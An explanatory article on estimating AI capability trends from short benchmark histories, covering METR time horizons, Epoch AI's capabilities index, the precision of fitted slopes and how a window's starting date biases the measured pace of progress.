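# Estimating AI capability trends from short benchmark histories that start at different times

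## What is a benchmark history, and how is a rate of progress read from it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers run AI models on it and usually report the percentage of tasks that each model gets right. A benchmark history, or series, is a list of models' scores on one benchmark, ordered by the models' release dates. When the scores are plotted against release date, the slope of a line fitted to the points estimates the change in capability per year. Most statements about how fast AI is improving are based on a slope of this kind.

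METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains the best-known series, which tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the AI developer Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. Fitting a slope to such data requires choosing a window, the span of release dates to include. Most benchmarks limit this choice because they give usable scores for only one to three years and start at different times.

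### Why raw percentages bend

Percentage scores make a poor vertical axis for plotting progress over a long period, because they barely change when a test is far too hard or far too easy for the models taking it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that the first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Scores change quickly between these extremes, so steady progress appears as an S-shaped curve.

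Analysts can straighten the curve by converting each percentage into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 88% has log-odds of about 2. Suppose that log-odds rise by 1 every six months, starting from −3. The scores are then about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Although the log-odds rise at a constant rate, progress on the raw scale seems to speed up and then slow down, with a gain of 7 points in the first six months, 23 in each of the two middle periods and 7 in the last.

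An analyst who converts scores to log-odds has to adjust for guessing, which alone earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and for mistakes in the answer key, which can keep the highest achievable score below 100%. Log-odds are also infinite at exactly 0% and 100%. And a unit of log-odds on one benchmark need not equal a unit on another, so the conversion doesn't make two benchmarks easier to compare. METR avoids this problem by using human working time, and Epoch AI by using a joint index.

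### Reading the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so (which of these files is a shell script?) and the longest about 30 hours. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, t. For each model the researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of success:

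p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 80% on the same curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These two horizons determine β, and the resulting curve predicts that the model will succeed about a third of the time on two-hour tasks.

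A two-hour time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, not how long the AI runs. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5's horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

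METR's trend chart is easiest to read with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling of the horizon takes up the same height. A straight line on such a chart means a constant doubling time.

### Reading the ECI

Epoch AI starts from the same S-shaped curve but does without human timings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

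where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its steepness. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together, from models that have taken overlapping sets of tests; as of June 2026 Epoch AI's *Overview* put the number of benchmarks at 41. Because extreme scores carry so little information, a model qualifies only with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

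Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, illustrate the role of steepness. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (steepness 0.08) | ARC-AGI (steepness 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

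The same ten-point gain in capability raises scores by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. In the raw histories, AI therefore appears to improve more than twice as fast at puzzles as at machine learning, but the whole difference comes from the tests.

Only the differences between models' ECI values are meaningful. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126.2 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, and a different S-shaped curve would space the models somewhat differently.

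### From points to a slope and a doubling time

The usual way to draw the line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. With release dates x and scores y, its slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Four models from 2025 will do as an example. The horizons come from the revised measurements that METR (2026) published in January, which put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes instead of 59. The last column holds the base-2 logarithm, which rises by 1 with each doubling.

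| Model | Release date | Years since first model | 50% horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 0 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 0.14 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 0.45 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 0.75 | 320 | 8.32 |

The average date is 0.33 years and the average log horizon is 7.22. The numerator is 1.01 and the denominator is 0.333, so the slope is about 3.0 doublings per year. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is one divided by the slope, which is 0.33 years, or four months. (With natural logarithms, it is 0.693 divided by the slope.) Four hand-picked models are weak evidence about the pace of AI, but METR's calculation has the same form. Kwa and colleagues fitted models from 2019 to early 2025 and got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. At that rate,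 the horizon doubles 1.7 times a year, growing by a factor of 3.3. METR's fits to later windows give shorter doubling times.

Epoch AI fits its ECI trend lines to models that scored higher than every model released before them. It finds a slope of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for the non-reasoning models that began with GPT-4. These slopes don't give doubling times for ECI itself, because the scale's zero is arbitrary and "twice the ECI" has no meaning. They can be converted roughly into doublings of METR's horizon, since 5 points corresponded to about one doubling when Epoch AI launched the index. If that still held, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months.

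Ho and colleagues translated capability scores into time horizons more carefully, using an earlier version of the scale. They fitted horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability, to models with both a capability score and a horizon score. Capability explained 85% of the variation in log horizon. At their frontier trend of 0.55 capability units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year, doubling roughly every four months.

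### Why the histories are short and start unevenly

Most benchmark histories end early because the benchmark saturates, meaning that models score so close to its ceiling that it no longer distinguishes between them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says this usually takes one to three years, which is plausible given the steepness figures. If record-setting models gain 14 ECI points a year, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

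Test designers could make a benchmark last longer by spreading its questions over a wider range of difficulty, but then only a few questions would fall near any one level of capability and the scores would be noisy, as the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. In practice, designers write new, harder tests, and METR has had to do so repeatedly. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue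 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that this update included tasks that would take people far longer still and some more open-ended ones.

A harder test usually has no early history, because older models score near zero on it. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every METR task longer than a minute. Kwa and colleagues first used only their longer tasks, which gave them nine models, two from 2023 and seven from 2024, and very wide error bars. They extended the history back to 2019 by writing 66 new tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. GPT-2 still could not run in METR's standard test set-up because it reads too little text at once, so the researchers entered zeros for it on all the longer tasks.

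Running old models on new tests can also be difficult. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 by the time METR wanted to test them, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest available substitutes and plotted them at the original release dates. For its January 2026 revision, METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, all from 2023 or later. Some of the others were no longer public, some needed major changes to the software through which they use tools, and some were so far behind the best models when they were released that they would hardly have affected the trend. Epoch AI's trend starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, the first model in its standard data that it considers to have been at the frontier.

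The recent end of a benchmark history also has gaps. METR skips some releases because it has limited capacity and each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

### What the slope does to a forecast

Forecasters often ask when AI will handle tasks that take a person a month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 working hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. That would take about 24 months at a doubling time of seven months, and 13.5 months at a doubling time of four. These figures are arithmetic rather than a forecast, because they assume that the pace stays constant and that the horizon means the same thing at 167 hours as at 16.

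In a long extrapolation, the slope matters far more than the starting level. Kwa and colleagues showed this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes and so needed roughly eight doublings to reach a month. At 218 days per doubling, that would take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

Over 3.4 doublings the advantage is much smaller. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human timings included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 16 hours were too high by that factor, reaching a month would take 1.2 more doublings. At seven months per doubling,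 that adds more than eight months, nearly as much as the ten-month difference between the results for the two doubling times above. The doubling time itself could also be off if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler says the available data cannot rule out.

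## How precise is a slope fitted to a few months of scores?

The line fitted to the four 2025 models in the worked example has a slope of 3.0 doublings a year, but the models don't lie exactly on it. The slope is less precise when the models are more scattered around the line or their release dates are closer together.

### The standard error of a slope

Suppose each score equals the value on a true line plus a chance error, and that the errors are independent with standard deviation σ. The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

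b = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄) / Sxx and Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The variances of independent errors add, each multiplied by its squared weight, so the variance of b is σ²Σwᵢ². The squared weights sum to 1/Sxx. The standard error of the slope, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is therefore

SE = σ / √Sxx

If n models come out at even intervals over T years, neighbouring models are T/(n − 1) years apart, and adding up the squared distances from the middle date gives

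Sxx = T² n(n + 1) / (12(n − 1))

The slope's variance is inversely proportional to the square of the window's length and roughly inversely proportional to the number of models. Doubling the window therefore halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models within the same window cuts it by less than 30%. Five models spread over one year give a standard error of 1.26σ, and five spread over two years give 0.63σ. Matching the two-year figure within a single year would take 28 models.

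Analysts usually have to estimate σ from the scatter around the fitted line. For the four models from 2025, σ is 0.34 doublings, which means a model's horizon typically differs from the trend by about 27%. The slope's standard error is 0.58 doublings a year. Because four points give only a rough estimate of σ, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual two. The interval runs from 0.5 to 5.5 doublings a year, so the doubling time could be anywhere from two months to nearly two years.

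The table below keeps σ at 0.34 and the slope at 3.0, and assumes one new model every quarter.

| Window | Models | Standard error (doublings per year) | 95% interval for the doubling time | Change in slope if the last score is off by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 0.96 | under a month to no growth at all | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 5 | 0.43 | 2.7 to 7.4 months | 0.80 |
| 2 years | 9 | 0.18 | 3.5 to 4.6 months | 0.27 |
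| 3 years | 13 | 0.10 | 3.7 to 4.3 months | 0.13 |

A year of quarterly scores can't distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one, and that difference shifted the forecast date for month-long tasks by ten months. Two years of quarterly scores could distinguish them if the errors really were independent.

### How far one score can tilt the line

The last column of the table comes from the weights. When n models are evenly spaced, the last one has the weight 6(n − 1) / (T n(n + 1)). For five quarterly models, the weights are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so the middle score has no effect on the slope and the first and last scores have the most.

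METR describes its error bars as historically about a factor of two in each direction, so an error of one unit, or a factor of two in the time horizon, is realistic. If the last of five quarterly horizons is twice its true value, the fitted slope is 3.8 doublings per year instead of 3.0, and the doubling time is 3.2 months instead of 4. With nine models over two years, the same error gives a slope of 3.27 and a doubling time of 3.7 months.

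A few tasks can cause an error nearly this large. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Most models moved by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks where the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. Both horizons are defensible, yet they differ by 0.74 doublings. If Opus 4.6 were the last of five quarterly models, using the lower horizon would reduce the slope by 0.6 doublings a year, which would lengthen a doubling time of four months to five.

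### Errors that models share

The textbook formula assumes that each model's error is independent of the next model's. Benchmark scores violate this assumption in two ways, which have opposite effects on the slope.

All the models in a series take the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues compared which tasks each model completes and found an average correlation of 0.73 between models. Much of this is because long tasks are hard for every model, but a correlation of 0.40 remained after they allowed for task length. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found similarities between models from different developers, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the resemblance, since each error is a forecast minus an outcome and the outcome is the same for all three models.

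An error that adds the same amount to every model's log horizon moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, because the weights sum to zero. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI given their length, for example, every horizon would be too long by a similar factor. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any particular model's horizon.

The cancellation fails when the tasks affect early and late models differently. The length assigned to an eight-hour task hardly matters for GPT-4, which fails such tasks anyway, but it matters for a model that solves half of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the enlarged task suite, shows the result. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. With the early points lower and the late ones higher, the doubling time since 2023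 went from 165 days to 131. (The two fits also used somewhat different sets of models.)

Similarity between successive models from one developer causes more error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more often in their wrong answers when they share a developer or base architecture. Overall benchmark scores show a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), in most generations Anthropic's models have scored higher on software benchmarks than their general capability would predict. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a pattern in scores, beyond general capability, that tracks Claude models, though it was only borderline significant. If a software series starts with OpenAI models and ends with several Claude models, the late scores will all be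 a little high, and the fitted slope will include the difference between the companies as if it were improvement over time.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the errors of neighbouring models are correlated. For example, if the errors of five quarterly models correlate at 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between models two places apart, and so on, the true standard error of the slope rises from 1.26σ to 1.39σ. But the scatter around the fitted line shrinks, because errors that drift together look like part of the trend. An analyst who estimates σ from that scatter would typically report a standard error of about 0.92σ, which is a third too low. With nine models over two years, it would be about 40% too low. A longer window still makes the slope more precise, but by less than the table suggests. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of this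 correlation for METR's series or for the ECI.

There is evidence that some such structure exists. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec compared models' actual success rates with the rates that METR's curves predict. Some groups of models deviated from the predictions together, and so did some groups of tasks. With a different formula for the success rate, the groups of models disappeared but the groups of tasks remained, which suggests that part of the pattern came from METR's choice of curve.

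### What a bootstrap captures

METR gets its intervals from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data. In each round, METR draws task families (groups of similar tasks) at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and recalculates the result. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times for their trend, and the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times gave the interval of 171 to 249 days.

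Drawing whole families and tasks avoids counting repeated runs as independent evidence. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calculates the 95% margin for 60 tasks with three attempts each. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin is 7.3 percentage points if attempts at the same task are independent, and 12.7 points if they always have the same result. METR's data are closer to the second case. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined sets of repeated runs by one model on one task. In 83% of the sets, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length.

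The choice of tasks matters because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. The essay *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizon estimates.

The intervals also confirm that a shorter window gives a less precise slope. For its original suite, METR gives a doubling time of 162 to 223 days since 2019 and 129 to 211 days since 2023. Converted to doublings per year, the second interval is nearly twice as wide, at 1.1 compared with 0.6.

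METR bootstraps each model's horizon separately, so the printed intervals don't account for the fact that a lucky draw of tasks would help both models. An interval for the difference between two models should therefore be somewhat narrower than the separate intervals imply, but it would still be far too wide for a 10% lead to mean much.

### What a bootstrap misses

A bootstrap over tasks keeps the list of models fixed. With unlimited tasks, its interval would shrink to zero, even though strong and weak releases would still scatter around the trend line. Leaving out this scatter is a minor problem for a trend over six years. Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models in a separate sensitivity analysis, and found that tasks and runs contributed most of the uncertainty about when AI will reach a one-month horizon. They were much less confident in their trend for 2024 and 2025, which was based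 on only six models.

Resampling the models is a crude method when there are so few. Five models allow only 126 different resamples, and about a third of the draws omit the newest model, which affects the slope more than most. The models also aren't a random sample. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it favours evaluations that bear on autonomy-related risks and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity.

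The intervals also leave out errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler's rerun showed that random errors of this kind hardly change the long-run slope. A consistent error in the lengths of the long tasks is more worrying. In the enlarged suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. According to METR, if those estimates tend to be too high or too low, the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be misjudged. Such an error would affect a slope fitted to 2025 alone much more than one fitted to all the data since 2019.

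A bootstrap can't detect a badly chosen curve either, because it refits the same curve every time. METR found that other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

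This matters for short windows from 2024 and early 2025, when METR's horizons rose from about 6 minutes for GPT-4o to 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores nearly matched METR's original horizons. METR's slope over that period may therefore measure the gain in ability well but the growth in task length poorly.

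### Short series in ecology

Ecologists have studied misleading short trends more systematically than AI researchers, because they have many long series that they can cut into pieces. *The broken window* (Bahlai, White and colleagues, 2021) used counts of fireflies trapped in Michigan from 2004 to 2015, which showed no trend over the full 12 years. It fitted a line to each of the 55 windows of three or more consecutive years, as if each were the whole study. In 27 of them the slope was statistically significant, meaning that a slope at least that steep would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no trend and the errors were independent.

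In the firefly data, windows had to be seven years long before at least 95% of their slopes fell within one standard deviation of the slope of the full series. Only 3 of the 21 windows of at least that length showed a significant trend, compared with about 70% of the shorter ones. The worst example came from a wider set of the same data, covering ten plant communities, in which a study confined to 2005 to 2008 would have found a steep decline with a p-value of 0.000003. The population rises and falls over about six years, and it was falling during those four.

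The firefly cycle is an extreme case of errors that drift together. Short windows also tended to fit a straight line better than long ones, so a close fit was falsely reassuring. The same caution applies when the scores of a few AI models happen to fall close to a line over six months.

*Minimum Time Required to Detect Population Trends* (White, 2019) estimates how many years of data are needed to detect a trend. White took 822 series of at least 35 years each, most of them for birds, and cut each into every possible run of consecutive years. He defined the required length as the shortest at which 80% of the runs gave a significant slope. It averaged 15.9 years, with 72% of populations needing at least 10 years and 31% at least 20. White notes that the overlapping runs are not independent. He also counted any significant slope as a detection, so some detections may be spurious.

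These numbers of years don't apply to AI, where the trend is far steeper relative to the noise, but the factors that determined them do. The steepness of the trend, the variability of the population and the correlation between successive years together accounted for 75% of the variation in required length. Traits such as lifespan and body mass added nothing once White had allowed for these three factors. No single minimum length would suit every benchmark either.

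A short series can still reflect the long-term trend. *When can we trust population trends* compared shortened pieces of 27,930 series of waterbird counts with the full series. According to Bahlai and colleagues' summary, short-term trends generally reflected the longer pattern, but it took many years of data to be confident that a population had no trend. AI scores are clearly rising, so the direction of the trend is easier to establish than the size of the slope. Bahlai and colleagues warn that the size can depend heavily on whether a study begins or ends at an unusual high or low.

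## Why does the starting date change the slope?

If the pace of progress has changed, two benchmark histories that start at different dates will give different slopes, even if every score is exact. In real series, the slope can also depend on whether there was a sudden jump near the start, whether the first model was unusually weak or strong, and why people built the benchmark when they did.

### When the pace changes inside the window

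In the earlier example of five quarterly models, the fitted slope is a sum of the scores with weights of −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. It can also be written as a weighted sum of the four gains between neighbouring models. Each gain raises every later score, so its weight is the sum of the later scores' weights, which is 0.8 for the first and last gains and 1.2 for the two in the middle. Since each gain covers a quarter of a year, it equals a quarter of the annual pace over that period. The fitted slope is therefore a weighted average of the four annual paces, with weights of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%.

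A least-squares slope is therefore a weighted average of the local slopes, and the weights peak in the middle of the window. (Raising the middle score alone still changes nothing, because it makes the second gap steeper and the third gap flatter by the same amount.) With many evenly spaced models over T years, the pace at time t after the start has the weight

w(t) = 6t(T − t) / T³

This is zero at both ends and 1.5 times the average at the midpoint. Adding up the weights over the first fraction f of the window gives 3f² − 2f³. If the pace is 1 during that part and 2 afterwards, then

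fitted slope = 2 − (3f² − 2f³)

Suppose the pace doubled from 1 to 2 on 1 January 2025 and two benchmarks tracked it perfectly until the end of that year. One history starts in January 2022, so the share of it before the change, f, is 0.75 and its fitted slope is 1.16. The other starts in September 2024, so f is 0.25 and the slope is 1.84. The second benchmark appears to show progress 1.6 times as fast, although both measured the same thing. Drawing a line from the first score to the last would instead give slopes of 1.25 and 1.75, a smaller but still misleading gap. All four estimates are below the current pace of 2.

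The formula also shows that a fitted slope responds slowly to a recent change of pace. If the pace changes nine tenths of the way through the window, the new pace gets only 2.8% of the weight. Uneven release dates change the exact weights, because a cluster of models shifts weight towards the dates around it.

### A jump soon after the start

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that capability on the ECI jumped once, when the first reasoning models came out, and then rose two to three times as fast as before. These models, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, were released in September 2024 and work through a problem at length before they answer. On o1-mini's release date, Epoch AI's trend line is at 137.3 for reasoning models and about 132.6 for non-reasoning models. The 4.7-point gap equals more than nine months of progress at the older pace of 6 points a year.

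The table gives slopes from six possible starting models to Claude Fable 5 (162.5 in June 2026). The end-to-end slope is the difference between the last and first scores divided by the years between them. The least-squares slope uses all record-setting models in the window, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier release.

| First model | Release | ECI | End-to-end slope (points per year) | Least-squares slope | Record-setting models |
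|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 11.2 | 13.6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 14 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 13 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 8 |

The end-to-end slope is steepest when the window starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last record-setting model before the jump. Starting earlier, at GPT-4, adds 15 months in which the best score rose by only 3.8 points, while starting later, at o1-mini, leaves out a 6.6-point gain that took 12 weeks. A window that starts just before a jump includes all of the gain and as little as possible of the slow period before it. Over the two years from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 4.7-point jump alone adds 2.4 points a year to the slope.

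In a least-squares fit to evenly spaced models, a jump of size J at fraction f of the window adds 6f(1 − f)J/T to the slope, where T is the window's length. This is nearly zero if the jump comes right after the start, because few models precede it. For a fixed end date, the contribution is largest when a third of the window lies before the jump, though slow progress in that third lowers the total slope. The least-squares column therefore peaks earlier, at Claude 3 Opus, where about a quarter of the window lies before the jump.

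It also explains why, in the first row, a line fitted to all 18 models since GPT-4 is nearly as steep as one fitted only to the 13 reasoning models, even though almost half of the longer window comes before the reasoning models. If the models were evenly spaced, paces of 6 and 14 points a year would average 10.4 over that window. The jump would add another 2.2 because it falls near the middle, where it raises the slope most. The remaining point comes from uneven release dates and from models that lie off the trend lines. AI did not sustain a pace of about 13.6 points a year before September 2024, but an analyst who saw only that slope might conclude that it had been improving at roughly that rate since early 2023.

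The 16.7 in the last row is weak evidence of a further speed-up. It comes from eight models over ten months, and its 95% interval runs from about 13 to 20 points a year, which includes 14.2.

### An unrepresentative first model

The slope dips to 13.4 for windows that start at o1 because o1 scored about 1.6 points above the trend line for reasoning models, and a high first point makes a slope shallower. The dip has little to do with the pace of AI. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7. The end-to-end slope would be 14.6 if o1's true capability were at the low end of that interval and 12.7 if it were at the high end.

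GPT-4 is a more striking case because the data contain two versions of it. The March 2023 version scored 126.2 and the June 2023 version scored 121.9, with overlapping intervals. Starting from the June version instead of the March version raises the end-to-end slope from 11.2 to 13.6 points a year. A dataset without the March version would therefore show progress about a fifth faster, even with every other score unchanged.

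Missing models have probably affected published comparisons. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields, including two series based on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One series used Epoch AI's results for each question on a mock version of the test, and the other used overall scores gathered from elsewhere. The second series was steeper, which METR thinks is probably because it lacked models from early 2024. Without those models, the series includes less of the slow period before reasoning models, as do the ECI windows that start in mid-2024.

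The same study's data for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, start with Claude 3 Haiku, the small, cheap model in a family whose strongest member was Claude 3 Opus. METR notes that Opus would plausibly have done much better. Anthropic released the two about a week apart, but their ECI scores differ by 9 points. In a series of five quarterly models, a first score that is 9 points too low adds 7.2 points a year (0.8 × 9) to the slope. That increase is half the recent pace of the frontier. With nine quarterly models over two years, the same error would still add 2.4 points a year.

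Restricting the data to record-setting models doesn't solve this problem. The first model in a dataset has no predecessors, so it always counts as record-setting, however weak it is.

Errors in task lengths can also lower the whole early part of a series. When Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, well below their estimate from METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The annotators who estimated how long each bug would take to fix had assumed an engineer who already knew the code somewhat. Their estimates were lower than the times METR measured for its contractors, especially on the easiest tasks. Weak models solve mainly easy tasks, so their horizons were too short and the growth since then looked too fast.

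### Benchmarks built where people expect progress

The starting date also depends on when someone chose to build the benchmark. METR suggests that designers may favour fields where AI is likely to improve in the months after publication, since a benchmark takes effort to make and attracts little attention if every model scores zero for years. If they do, a new benchmark will tend to start near the beginning of a period of rapid progress in its field. The measured progress would be real, but an average over such benchmarks would overstate the pace of AI progress in general.

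The evidence for this is thin. In METR's comparison, self-driving was the only series that didn't come from a benchmark, and it was by far the slowest, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. But driving differs from answering questions in many other ways, and a single series can't show which difference explains the slower growth. Relatedly, Epoch AI's study of acceleration found that the three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where a computer can easily check the answers.

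Some benchmark designers filter out problems that the best models of the day can solve. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a revised version of the original time-horizon paper, cites HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples and raises the concern that this filtering makes AI look worse compared with people. The filtering should also make the first months of the series too steep.

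Two equally capable models might each solve half of a large pool of questions, though not exactly the same half. If a benchmark designer keeps only the questions that the older model failed, the older model scores 0%, while the newer one might score 30%. The series then starts with a gain of 30 points even though capability hasn't changed. The questions weren't chosen because later models failed them, so the bias affects only the start of the series and matters less as the series grows.

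Leaving out the models the designer used as a filter would remove most of this false gain. Correcting for the choice of field is harder, because the data contain no benchmarks for the fields with slow progress that nobody chose.

### METR's doubling times by starting year

METR's series is long enough to show how much the starting date matters within a single dataset. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting years on both the old and new suites, with all windows ending in November 2025.

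| Window starts in | Original suite: doubling time in days (95% interval) | Record-setting models | Enlarged suite: doubling time in days (95% interval) | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 17 | 196 | 14 |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 14 | 131 (107–161) | 11 |
| 2024 | 109 | fewer than 14 | 89 | fewer than 11 |

The 14 models for the enlarged suite since 2019 include GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose horizons METR carried over from the original suite. METR gave no intervals for the windows that start in 2024.

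On the enlarged suite, moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half, from about six and a half months to three. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human timings has a much smaller effect, at most 10%.

Part of the difference between the 2023 and 2024 rows comes from a plateau in 2023. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes two years later. Calculated from the endpoints alone, the doubling time is 151 days starting from the March version and 116 days starting from the November version. The second figure is almost a quarter shorter because it leaves out eight months with almost no growth.

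These figures predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted success curves. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so growth since 2023 is slightly slower than the table suggests. For example, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would lengthen the 116-day doubling time to 122 days.

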